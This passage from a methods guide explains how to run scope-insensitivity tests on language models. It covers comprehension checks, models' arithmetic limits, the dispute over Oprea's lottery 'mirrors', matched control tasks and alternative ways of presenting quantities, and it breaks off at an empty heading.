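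Such errors can also be hard to spot in a model's reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted a faulty unit conversion in the reasoning and had the model continue from there. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini carried the error forward, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. The researchers warn that many of their questions did not specify a unit for the answer; a comprehension check should always specify one.

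The check must also allow the same amount of written reasoning as the valuation item. If the valuation item demands an immediate figure, a model that passes the check by writing out the calculation has shown a skill it could not use in the valuation. When only the valuation item allows written reasoning, the check can fail a model that would have worked out the total during the valuation. If there is time, the check can be run both ways. A model that passes only with written reasoning probably understood the prompt but could not do the calculation at once.

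### What current models can do

Without written reasoning, recent models still differ enormously at arithmetic. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 of them on products of two four-digit numbers and on sums with five to seven nested steps. Each prompt included ten examples that gave only the answer. These are some of the scores:

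| Model | Nested arithmetic, % correct | Four-digit products, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 99.3 |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the models, partly because some companies' systems did not let them control the start of the answer. But the differences between a single model's scores matter for scope tests. Qwen3.5 multiplied two four-digit numbers almost perfectly but failed four out of five nested problems. A model may be unable to answer a valuation item immediately if it has to combine a share of the staff, the days lost and a daily wage, even if each step is easy.

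More reasoning helps most with unusually long numbers. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on many small tasks involving numbers. Raising Gemini 3's reasoning from minimal to high increased its accuracy from 63% to 85% on numbers beyond the usual length, but lowered it from 93% to 86% on numbers of ordinary length. Every model was better at tasks such as comparing numbers and changing their format than at calculating with them.

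Ni also found that skill at isolated tasks did not predict skill at problems written in prose. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score on the isolated tasks but scored 97% on a set of school word problems, while Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26%. The 26% is hard to believe as a measure of number skill. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the same problems but 86% on versions with an extra clause, which should have been harder. Some of the low scores probably reflect the answer format.

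In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked the frontier models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, typically by carrying wrongly or misaligning the two numbers. Few scope tests need more than ten digits, so this weakness rarely matters for them.

Comparing round whole numbers, subtracting them and finding their ratio are close to trivial for the strongest current models. The check still takes little effort to run, and if such a model fails it, the tester should first suspect an ambiguous prompt or a scoring fault. Checks remain informative for small or old models, for totals that a model must work out in several steps without writing out its reasoning, and for quantities in mixed units.

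Strong models can also choose the wrong calculation. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that the best models on accounting tasks, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reliably located the right inputs but made mistakes in judgement and multi-step logic. In *SAHM* (2026), a set of Arabic finance tests, 20% of GPT-5's accounting errors were slips in calculation, while 70% came from misunderstood or confused concepts. The question in a check should therefore be how many patient-days of pain the batch will cause, rather than what 200,000 × 3 is, so that the model has to decide what to multiply.

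### Wording variants and guessing

A check needs more than one wording, because a model may fail on the format of a question rather than on the numbers. Cacioli's original prompts produced answers at chance level until the options were labelled A and B. Even then, Mistral 7B scored 50% on plain pairs such as 47 and 83, because it chose by position. Cacioli concluded that the model could not use its number representations to make comparisons, and that the format was not the cause. But in another experiment in the same paper, both main models got more than 97% of plain-number comparisons right, so Mistral could evidently compare numbers in some formats.

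The easiest protection is to ask every two-way question in both orders and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that always picks the first option then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The tester can also ask which amount is smaller. Sasaki and colleagues found that their models tended to do slightly better when the question asked for the larger amount and when it spelled out the units.

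Yes-or-no checks need some questions whose right answer is no, because a model that tends to agree would pass a check made up only of true statements. The models that Mahendra and colleagues tested did reasonably well when the second sentence followed from the first, but struggled when it contradicted the first or when there was too little information to decide. A question that the prompt does not answer, such as how many of the 200 patients are children, is also useful, because a model that gives a number has invented it.

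Answers to open questions about ratios are harder to guess, though 1,000 is an obvious guess when the amounts are 200 and 200,000. Using 240 and 180,000 in the valuation item from the start makes the ratio 750, which a model is unlikely to guess.

### Repeated draws and pass marks

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each check as many times as the valuation item, with the same sampling settings. At a temperature of 0, the setting that makes answers most predictable, repeating a check adds little. Atta-Duncan reran ten prompts at this setting, and four of the five systems gave identical answers every time. The fifth changed one answer, from 33.79 to 33.7925.

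Repeating a question measures how stable the answer is, but it can't replace asking different questions. A model that always picks the first option will get the same question right 100 times out of 100 if the right answer comes first. On ten different two-option questions, a model that guesses at random gets nine or more right about 1% of the time and eight or more about 5% of the time.

A perfect score on a small check doesn't show that a model rarely makes errors. If a model answers 30 out of 30 independent questions correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a mistake.

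Atta-Duncan used a stricter score that counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. Mistral Small 4 solved 97% of problems in their standard form but only 85% in every form. The same standard suits a comprehension check, since a model that interprets the amounts correctly should still do so when the wording changes. But the pass mark has to allow for the number of versions, because a model that gets each of five versions right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 77% of the time.

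There is no formula for the right pass mark. Atta-Duncan decided before comparing the systems that a drop of three percentage points would count as material, and described this as a practical choice. In a scope test, the kind of error matters as much as the rate. A model that values the larger harm more will still usually give it higher values if it misreads one prompt in twenty at random, but not if it always treats 200,000 as 200. The tester should set the pass mark in advance and also look at the wrong answers.

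The scoring also needs to be checked. Atta-Duncan's scoring program did not accept answers such as 8.23 × 10³, which caused most of what first looked like a widespread collapse in accuracy. Bie and colleagues' rule was too lenient. It accepted any correct string of digits in the response, so it would pass a model that mentioned the right sum but gave a wrong one as its final answer. Reading a sample of passed and failed answers catches both faults. For percentages, the tester also has to decide beforehand how much rounding to accept.

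The tester should record the reasoning setting for every call. An earlier version of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 cases right at low reasoning effort. No saved code could account for that figure. In a rerun of the same 11 cases with full logs, the model got all of them right.

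## Adding a matched task with no value question

A model can pass a comprehension check and still mishandle the same numbers in the valuation item. The need to multiply is almost explicit in a question about patient-days of pain, but the model has to work out for itself that the total matters when the question is how much the health service should spend. The check also gives only a pass or a fail, which the tester can't compare with a series of values.

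A matched control task solves both problems. It keeps the numbers, wording and answer format of the valuation item but has a correct answer at every quantity. The tester runs it over the full range and plots the answers as a second line on the graph. If that line is also flat, the flat valuations may not reflect what the model values. The best-known example comes from experiments on how people value gambles, and the dispute over it shows how a matched control can go wrong.

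### Lotteries and their mirrors

People tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average payout of $22.50. For losses, both tendencies reverse. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. In their 1979 prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed it to probability weighting, in which people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. The pattern resembles scope insensitivity, because the chance of winning rises ninefold while the stated value rises by much less.

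Economists often attribute the pattern to people liking some risks and disliking others. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested another explanation, that people find it hard to value anything described to them in pieces. To test this, he removed the risk but kept the description the same.

Each item in Oprea's experiment was a set of 100 boxes with money in them. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the version he called a mirror, the computer opened all 100 boxes and paid out the total divided by 100, so the participant was certain to get the lottery's average payout.

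Take the set with $25 in 10 boxes and nothing in the other 90. As a lottery, it is a 10% chance of $25. As a mirror, it pays

$$\frac{10 \times \$25 + 90 \times \$0}{100} = \$2.50$$

To value either version, participants chose between the boxes and a sure sum that rose by $1 with each row of a list. Oprea took the midpoint between the two rows where they switched as their value. Someone who preferred the boxes to $2 but preferred $3 to the boxes valued them at $2.50, and someone who switched between $5 and $6 valued them at $5.50. A value of $5.50 may be reasonable for the lottery if the person enjoys long shots, but it is a mistake for the mirror, because the person has turned down a sure $5 for boxes that pay a sure $2.50.

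The main group of 184 people, recruited online, valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. They were randomly assigned to do either all the lotteries or all the mirrors first. Two of the items mixed gains with losses to measure loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

People misvalued the mirrors in the same directions as their lottery values departed from the average payout. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who strayed further in one task tended to stray further in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Asked afterwards, 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

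Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to have caused the errors. Oprea gave another group 4 boxes instead of 100, and in some items $20 instead of $25, and the errors hardly changed. University students playing for five times the money showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both tasks, and their pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concluded that people used a rough shortcut to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. In a scope test, this would be an application failure. A quiz on percentages would have missed it, since someone who knows that 10% of $25 is $2.50 can still switch at $5.50.

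### What the comprehension questions showed

Oprea's conclusion holds only if people knew the mirrors carried no risk. Anyone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would have valued it as one, and that mistake alone would have made their valuations match across the two tasks.

Before each block, participants answered four questions about a set with $16 in 50 boxes and nothing in the other 50. For each question, they chose 0%, 50% or 100% as the chance that a particular sum would be added to their earnings.

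| Sum added to earnings | Right answer, lottery | Right answer, mirror |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 50% | 0% |
| $8 | 0% | 100% |
| $4 | 0% | 0% |
| $0 | 50% | 0% |

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Oprea's data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75% of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid, and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this reading, the match between the two tasks came from people who hadn't understood the experiment.

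The 75% figure can occur even when accuracy on each question is fairly high. Someone who answers each of the eight questions correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 75% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Incoherent answers are a sign of confusion that is harder to dismiss. Uri Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave such answers, for example by valuing 10% of $25 more than 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even the participants who made no comprehension errors were incoherent 12.4% of the time, more often than the whole sample in any earlier study Simonsohn's team compared.

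Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that he had intended the questions as training, not as a measurement. Participants could guess as often as they liked, the software corrected them, and nobody earned anything for being right the first time. Many probably clicked something and waited for the correction.

The training also seems to have worked. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last, ending slightly below the error rate on the $4 question. Mistakes on the $4 question can only come from carelessness, because its answer is the same in both tasks. Only 12% of all errors were mistakes on the last question of the kind that someone confusing the two tasks would make.

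Oprea then tried filters that excluded fewer people, for instance only those who still gave a confused answer at the end of the training. With each filter, even the median mirror value differed from the true payout in the direction prospect theory predicts. So the result Banki and colleagues reported depends on excluding everyone who ever made a mistake. That doesn't make their filter wrong, but both sides chose their filters after the data were collected.

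### The mean and the median

In the other defense, Oprea accepts the strict filter and looks only at people with no comprehension errors. Their median mirror value was right or close to it, but their mean was off in the predicted direction on every item that tested the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. Their mirror errors and lottery errors were also about as strongly correlated as in the full sample. Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic for these data because a small change in a few people's answers could move it.

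Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, disputed this. He resampled the data 150 times, and for most mirrors the median was exactly the same every time. But almost nobody gave a value near the mean. On the mirror worth $2.50, only about 3% of these participants did. Oprea replied that the median hides how lopsided the mistakes are. For both mirrors and lotteries, people were about three times as likely to err in the direction of prospect theory as in the opposite direction.

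The median and the mean are both correct. Many of the error-free participants got the mirrors exactly right, and a minority made sizeable mistakes, mostly in the same direction. The median reflects the people who got it right, while the mean combines them with everyone else. Simonsohn came to prefer a third statistic, the share of people who show the predicted effect, which seems sensible for a question about how people behave.

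### How careless answers drift to the middle

Careless clicking would produce mistakes that run three to one in the predicted direction, just as a bias in how people think would. Suppose the list of sure sums runs from $0 to $25. The mirror for 10% of $25 is worth $2.50, and nine tenths of the list lies above that. Someone who picks a row at random will therefore overvalue it 90% of the time, and will undervalue the 90% mirror just as often. The figure is 75% for the 25% and 75% mirrors. On these items, random answers err in the direction prospect theory predicts three to nine times as often as in the other direction.

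The effect on the average is easy to work out. If a share $q$ of the answers is random with an average of $m$, and everyone else gives the correct value $v$, then

$$\text{mean} = (1-q)\,v + q\,m$$

With 30% of the answers spread evenly over the list, $m$ is $12.50 and the results look like this:

| Mirror | Correct value | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
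| 50% of $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $19.50 |

Between the smallest and the largest item, the means have an elasticity of 0.58, compared with 1 for the correct values. In this example, the gap comes entirely from the three people in ten who aren't paying attention, not from anyone misjudging a percentage. The other seven are exactly right.

The same thing can flatten a scope test, even when the answer scale has no middle. If a model falls back on $500 in three runs out of ten, whatever the amount of harm, then $m$ is $500 and the average rises too slowly as the harm increases. The ceiling on a rating scale is a different problem, because it limits even a careful respondent.

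Oprea agrees that careless answers can drift like this. In his first reply to Data Colada, he argued that Simonsohn was describing the behavior that mirrors were designed to measure. Drift can also have a more reasonable cause than random clicking. *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* (Vieider, 2024) models a person who perceives chances and rewards imprecisely, combines those perceptions with prior expectations, and so responds too weakly to both the chances and the rewards.

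The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. If inattention distorts the mirrors, it probably distorts the lotteries too, and then the lottery values are a poor measure of anyone's taste for risk. Inattention does weaken the argument from the correlation. A person who clicks carelessly in one task will probably click carelessly in the other, so errors in the two tasks would be correlated even without a shared way of thinking about percentages.

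One remedy is to ask for a choice instead of a value. Given a choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, people who answer at random split evenly, which pulls the result toward no preference instead of creating the fourfold pattern. Experiments with such choices have produced conflicting results. George Wu, a co-author of the critique, ran one in *There Is No Smoke with Mirrors When Instructions Are Clear* (2025). According to Simonsohn's summary, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the boxes were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, only half of them took the 10% lottery, while prospect theory predicts a majority. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

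### A larger test of the method

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work since then, with experiments on more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between two bags of colored tickets. A typical risky task offered $16 for sure or a 50% chance of $30. In the riskless version, every ticket in the second bag paid the same sum, written as a calculation such as 0.5 × $30, so the right choice was the larger amount.

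The plain sum was $1 above the average payout in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. Someone who always took the larger amount would therefore choose the plain sum 50% of the time. The excess over 50% measures caution in the risky tasks, and in the riskless tasks it measures an error that looks like caution.

| Condition | Plain sum chosen, risky tasks | Plain sum chosen, riskless tasks |
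|---|---|---|
| Tickets, no extra help | 76% | 64% |
| Tickets, participants described the payoffs before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

The extra help hardly changed the risky choices, but it removed most of the resemblance between the two tasks. Participants' written descriptions show why. In 12% of the riskless tasks, they described at least one option as a gamble, and in those cases they took the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks.

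These experiments also count against Oprea's claim that the training cleared up the confusion. In the ticket experiment, people who had made quiz errors about riskless tasks were more likely to misread such tasks later, even though the software had corrected them. Bernheim and colleagues used a different quiz there, so the finding doesn't prove that Oprea's participants stayed confused, but it does mean that testers can't assume correction works.

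Oprea had also suggested that quiz errors mostly identify people who make little effort in any task. If so, people without quiz errors should have shown weaker patterns in the risky tasks too. Their patterns were slightly stronger, although Oprea had found the opposite in his own data.

With the reminder, people still picked the smaller amount in 27% of the riskless choices in Oprea's format, compared with 31% without it, but their mistakes were mostly no longer biased toward the plain sum. A matched task can therefore produce many errors that don't explain the pattern it was built to explain, and a tester can't tell from the error rate alone whether they do.

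The claim that most of the fourfold pattern is a mistake now looks much weaker than it did in 2024. The mirror is still a good idea, provided that the experimenter can show that people knew which task they were doing. Bernheim and colleagues warn against judging the design of such a control by whether its results match the main task, since the match is what the control is supposed to test. Instead, they list the possible causes of errors in the control and ask whether each would also operate in the main task.

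### What a shared error implies

Even a perfect match would leave open whether an error that also appears without a value question can still be about value. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make the same errors with and without risk, and expects better experiments to confirm it. He denies that this counts against prospect theory, because attitudes to risk can share features with other judgments and still be attitudes to risk. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, and never considered its patterns rational or limited to gambling.

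Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea says in a footnote that he uses the word only for a ranking that should count in judging what is good for the person. Economists more often use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, including mistakes.

Wakker's objection applies to scope tests. Suppose a model's payments to avoid harm don't change with the amount of harm, and its answers to a matched control task are equally insensitive to the numbers. Difficulty understanding the numbers is then enough to explain the payments, so they don't establish that the model is indifferent to the larger harm or that it has no values.

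### A matched pair for a language model

In a test on a model, both tasks can begin with the same text: "An AI system is due to spend 300 hours sorting abusive messages, work it avoids when it can. Two staff members will be on duty throughout, whether the system or a simple keyword filter does the sorting."

- **Valuation item:** What is the most, in dollars, that the company should pay to have the filter do the sorting instead? Answer with one number.
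- **Matched control task:** How many staff hours will the company need to cover the sorting? Answer with one number.

The tester runs both tasks with 30, 300 and 3,000 hours, each in its own conversation and with the same settings. The correct answers to the control are 60, 600 and 6,000, which gives an elasticity of exactly 1.

Small details in the text can affect the results. If the text mentioned one member of staff instead of two, a model could pass the control by copying the number of hours. If the filter needed no staff, the company would save wages by using it, so the payments could rise with the hours for a reason unrelated to the system's welfare.

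The match isn't perfect, because one answer is in dollars and the other in hours. Adding an hourly wage and asking for the cost of the staff would put both answers in dollars, but it would also give the model a price per hour to use in the valuation. Another control could state that the company has agreed to pay $15 for each hour avoided and ask for the total, which is $4,500 for 300 hours. That is closer to Oprea's mirrors, since both answers are sums of money for the same thing, but the agreed rate can appear only in the control, and it makes the multiplication obvious. Researchers who have time to run both controls can see whether the unit of the answer matters.

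These invented results for two models show what the comparison adds:

| Model | Task | 30 hours | 300 hours | 3,000 hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff hours | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
| A | Payment | $400 | $500 | $600 | 0.09 |
| B | Staff hours | 60 | 150 | 400 | 0.41 |
| B | Payment | $400 | $900 | $2,500 | 0.40 |

Model B's payments rise more with the amount of unpleasant work than Model A's do. They rise about as fast as Model B's staff-hour answers in the control, which should have risen in proportion to the work, so trouble with the numbers could fully explain why its payments rise less than proportionally. Model A made no mistakes with the same numbers, so its flat payments need another explanation. Correct answers in the control have an elasticity of 1, but the payments need not, since someone may reasonably think that the first hours of a bad job are worse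 than the last.

With many runs, one regression gives both slopes:

$$\ln y = a + b\,\ln Q + c\,T + d\,(T \times \ln Q)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $Q$ is the number of hours, and $T$ is 0 for the control and 1 for the valuation. The control's elasticity is $b$ and the valuation's is $b+d$. The tester should report $d$, the gap between them, with its margin of error. Finding that only one slope differs significantly from zero is not enough, because the two slopes may still not differ significantly from each other. Answers of zero have no logarithm, so the tester has to count them separately, along with refusals.

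### Rules to settle before the first run

Much of the dispute over mirrors arose because one side wrote the questions as training and the other used them as a filter. Anyone running a scope test should decide beforehand whether to use the comprehension checks as training or as a filter.

After training with corrections, the respondent should answer new questions without feedback, and only those answers should count as evidence of understanding. A model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so its training has to take place in the same conversation as the valuation item. The values it gives may therefore differ from those it would give without training.

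A filter needs a pass mark fixed in advance, and results should be reported both with and without the excluded answers. It will let through some bad answers and exclude some good ones. In the experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, about a quarter of the wrong riskless choices came from people who had just described both options correctly, and when people had described the options wrongly, they still made the right choice 65% of the time.

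Filtering also works differently for a model. Oprea's critics could drop a person based on their quiz answers because the same person had also valued the boxes. If a model takes the check in a separate conversation, no run of the check is connected to a particular run of the valuation item, so a failed check is no reason to drop any one valuation. The tester can then exclude only a whole model or a whole version of the prompt.

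For the same reason, 100 runs of one model can't reproduce Oprea's correlation between people. That requires respondents that differ from one another, such as a few dozen models. A tester with only one model could write many versions of the story, each with a different unpleasant task, and check whether the versions with the flattest control answers also have the flattest payments.

Finally, the tester should publish every answer to both tasks, or at least plot the answers at each quantity. The mean, the median and the share of runs in which the larger amount got the larger answer can each lead to a different conclusion, as they did with the mirrors. A plot would show whether a model's payments all rise a little or most rise in proportion to the quantity while the rest stay at $500.

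## Changing how the quantity is shown

A matched control task tests whether the model understands the numbers outside the valuation question. The tester can also keep that question and change how the quantity is shown. If a model gives 8 victims and 240 victims the same value because it handles numerals badly, its answers should rise with the number of victims when the quantity is shown in a form that doesn't require the missing skill.

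This is a smaller version of the contaminated medicine story: "A batch of medicine is contaminated. Unless the health service destroys it, it will give 240 patients three days of severe pain each. What is the most, in dollars, that the service should spend to prevent this? Answer with one number." A second version has 8 patients. The numbers are small because one of the alternative formats lists every patient.

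| Format | Text about the larger batch | Skill the model no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | "An earlier batch gave 8 patients three days of severe pain each. This one will do the same to 30 times as many." | Working out how the amounts compare |
| Verbal quantifier | "It will give hundreds of patients three days of severe pain each." | Reading the digits |
| List | "It will give each of these patients three days of severe pain: patient 1, patient 2, patient 3", and so on to patient 240 | Turning a numeral into an amount |
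| Worked calculation | "It will give 240 patients three days of severe pain each. 240 × 3 = 720 patient-days of severe pain." | Choosing and doing the multiplication |

Each format also changes something besides the skill, and that change alone could raise the answers. The tester needs a control that makes the same change but doesn't make the quantity easier to understand. If the answers rise as much in the control as in the new format, the original numerals may not have been the problem.

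### Ratios

The phrase "30 times as many" in a prompt suggests that the answer should be 30 times something, so a model could multiply a stock figure by 30 without considering the patients. The ratio also refers to an earlier batch, and mentioning a second case can change the answers however the numbers are expressed.

To test for the hint, the tester can keep the number of patients at 8 and attach the ratio to an irrelevant detail: "The factory is 30 times as far from the sea as the company's first one." In the comparison version, the two factories are equally far from the sea. The harm is the same in both versions, so any difference between the answers comes from the ratio itself.

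People can respond differently to a percentage and to the amount it stands for. In *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities*, Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2018) asked 145 students to choose between two gambles on a pot of $3,100. One offered a 25% chance of $2,170 and the other a 20% chance of $2,976. When students saw the prizes in dollars, 51.4% chose the safer gamble, but only 24.7% did when they saw the same prizes as 70% and 96% of the pot.

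Their explanation is that people are most sensitive to differences near a landmark on the scale. Dollar amounts have a landmark at zero, so large sums seem much alike. Percentages also have one at 100, so 96% stands out from 70%.

Switching from counts to percentages also weakened the effect of wording when lives were at stake. About 1,000 people read that a disaster would kill all 600 inhabitants of a village, and chose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the text gave the outcomes as counts, 69.4% took the certain option if it described people saved, and 36.8% if it described the same outcomes as deaths. When it gave percentages, the figures were 65.3% and 51.8%, so the gap shrank from 33 percentage points to 14.

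Poor arithmetic does not explain these results well. Müller-Trede and colleagues repeated the gamble with pots of $1,000 and $100. The effect persisted even with the $100 pot, where 96% is $96, though it was somewhat less robust.

A respondent can therefore read two forms of a number correctly and still value them differently. If a model's answers start to rise when the tester switches from counts to percentages, the tester can't conclude that the model had misread the counts. Multiples of an earlier case are safer in this respect than shares of a whole, because a multiple has no upper limit to act as a landmark.

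### Words

The phrase "hundreds of patients" fits both 240 and 900. Without an exact quantity, the tester can't calculate an elasticity and can check only whether the larger harm gets a higher value. Words also have a tone, so "a few patients" may make the matter sound minor in a way that the numeral 8 does not.

One control is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many patients each phrase means in this story. If it takes "a few" to mean 5 and "hundreds" to mean 300, the tester can treat the harm in the "hundreds" version as 60 times as large. Another control is to leave the numeral in place and use the same words for something irrelevant, such as the number of trees around the factory.

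The best-known test that presents a quantity to models in both numbers and words is *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues. They asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. They told the models that picking 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". In one version they rated the pain from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst imaginable. In the other they used one of eight labels, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model played 50 times at each level. When the prompt mentioned no pain, all nine picked 3 every time.

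These are the percentages of runs in which four of the models accepted the pain for the extra point:

| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 10 | "Extremely mild" | "Moderate" | "Very intense" | "Excruciating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 98 | 98 | 86 | 0 | 86 | 100 | 10 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
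| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o traded points against pain only when the pain's intensity was given as a number. It nearly always accepted pain rated 1 or 2, but it avoided even "extremely mild" pain in 90% of runs. A tester who used only words would have concluded that GPT-4o prioritized avoiding pain over points at any intensity. Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite when pain was described in words, taking the points every time whatever the intensity. With numbers, it began to avoid the pain at the highest ratings.

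A second game attached pleasure to picking 2, so the model had to give up a point to get it. GPT-4o mini traded off only when the pleasure was described in words, giving up the point in 2% of runs for "extremely mild" pleasure and in all runs for "intense" pleasure. With numbers, it already gave up the point in 90% of runs at the lowest rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded off on both pain scales but on neither pleasure scale. Only Command R+ traded off on all four scales. Oddly, near the top of the verbal pain scale, it never accepted "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain in 98% of runs.

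Keeling and colleagues suspect that some models did not register the intended order of the labels. Claude 3 Opus's results give this some support. The model refused to play in 76% of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", but in only 8% when it was "excruciating". *Beyond Mimicry* raises the possibility that the word "extremely" makes "extremely mild" look severe. GPT-4o's results don't fit this well, since the model avoided "mild" pain just as often as "extremely mild" pain. A comprehension check asking which of two labels meant worse pain would have tested both ideas.

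The numeric prompt given to Command R+ also described the ends of the scale, so it was clear that 10 was the maximum. The verbal prompt gave one label with no others to compare it with, and nothing in it showed that "excruciating" was the top label. Printing all eight labels in order would make the comparison fairer.

### Later versions of the pain game

*Beyond Mimicry* kept the numbers but dropped the words "pain" and "pleasure", because a model might react to their everyday associations. It replaced them with events such as shutdown, deletion, free time and a loss of computing capacity, each with a rank from 0 to 10. Rank 0 meant the event would not happen, which tested whether a model responded to the event or just to the words for it.

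The rank had a statistically significant relationship with the choices in 23 of the 48 model-event pairings. Far fewer pairings were classified as showing coherent preferences (10.4% in the abstract, 8.3% in the introduction), because that stricter classification also considered the size and pattern of the changes.

These results can't show whether concrete events work better than the word "pain", since the events differ in importance. The ranks were also vague, with rank 10 for free time defined as "the longest time block" and no number of hours given. A model could correctly answer that 8 is twice 4 and still lack the information to work out how much free time was on offer, so flat answers here could come from an unclear quantity.

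In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) ran the original game with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The model avoided pain almost completely whether the intensity was given as a number or a word, but how often it chose pleasure varied with the format. They also found that simple linear models could recover the stated intensity from Gemma's internal activity.

The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the intensity, even though its choices about pain hardly depended on it. That counts against the idea that the model failed to encode the number. But the linear models were fitted and scored on the same prompts, and a language model might not use a number that its internal activity contains.

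### Lists

A list of 240 patients is about 30 times as long as a list of 8, and a model may give more weight to whatever takes up more of the prompt. Reusens and colleagues found signs of this in their hotel dilemmas. When they cut the prompt's explanation that access to the hotel's club included breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama 3.3 70B's implied willingness to pay for the club fell from about 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. The amounts for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell similarly.

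They also added two sentences about the harbor view. Its value almost doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Length may not be the only reason, because the new sentences praised the sunsets and the boats of famous people. Converting the prices to US dollars made the numerals about an eighth as large but changed most of the results fairly little.

To control for length, both lists can have 240 lines. In the version with 8 patients, the other 232 lines can hold something irrelevant, such as stock codes for office furniture. Patients who will come to no harm would be poor filler because they would turn the amounts into proportions (8 out of 240 against 240 out of 240), and a proportion can affect the answer by itself.

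Lists also require the model to count, and a model that doesn't count the lines may detect only that there are many. Asking it in a separate conversation how many patients are on the list shows whether it can count them.

For human respondents, the equivalent of a list is a picture with a mark for each person. In a 2001 study by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, an array of dots helped produce nearly proportional payments for a side-impact airbag. Sund (2009), in *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*, tried the same aid in a Swedish postal survey but did not get nearly proportional payments.

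The survey asked what people would pay each year for a public program to put more defibrillators in their municipality. Some respondents read that the program would raise survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital from 5% to 10%. Others read that it would raise survival to 15%, twice the improvement. Half of the 1,400 questionnaires showed 10,000 small squares, one for each person in a small town, with 67 in black. The other half had a table where people could look up a municipality the size of their own.

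| Aid | Median payment, 5% to 10% | Median payment, 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Array of squares | 1,482 kronor | 889 kronor |
| Table by municipality | 1,308 kronor | 1,196 kronor |

With the squares, the elasticity is about −0.74. The drop is uncertain, because the groups with the larger improvement saw only two prices and the margin of error on the 889 kronor runs from 80 to more than 25,000. When asked an open question about the most they would pay, respondents also gave a lower average for the larger improvement, 543 kronor against 1,016 for the smaller one. But that difference disappeared when Sund adjusted for age, income and other characteristics. The survey is therefore better evidence that the squares did not produce a rise than that they caused a fall.

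The design of the picture may be to blame. The black squares stood for the people who would have a cardiac arrest. The program did not change that number, so both groups would have seen 67 black squares, however many people it saved. Sund notes that the array showed the level of risk, while the change appeared only in the text. Some respondents may also have doubted that survival could reach 15%. A tester could make the same design mistake in a prompt by listing everyone who took the medicine instead of everyone it will harm.

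### Worked calculations

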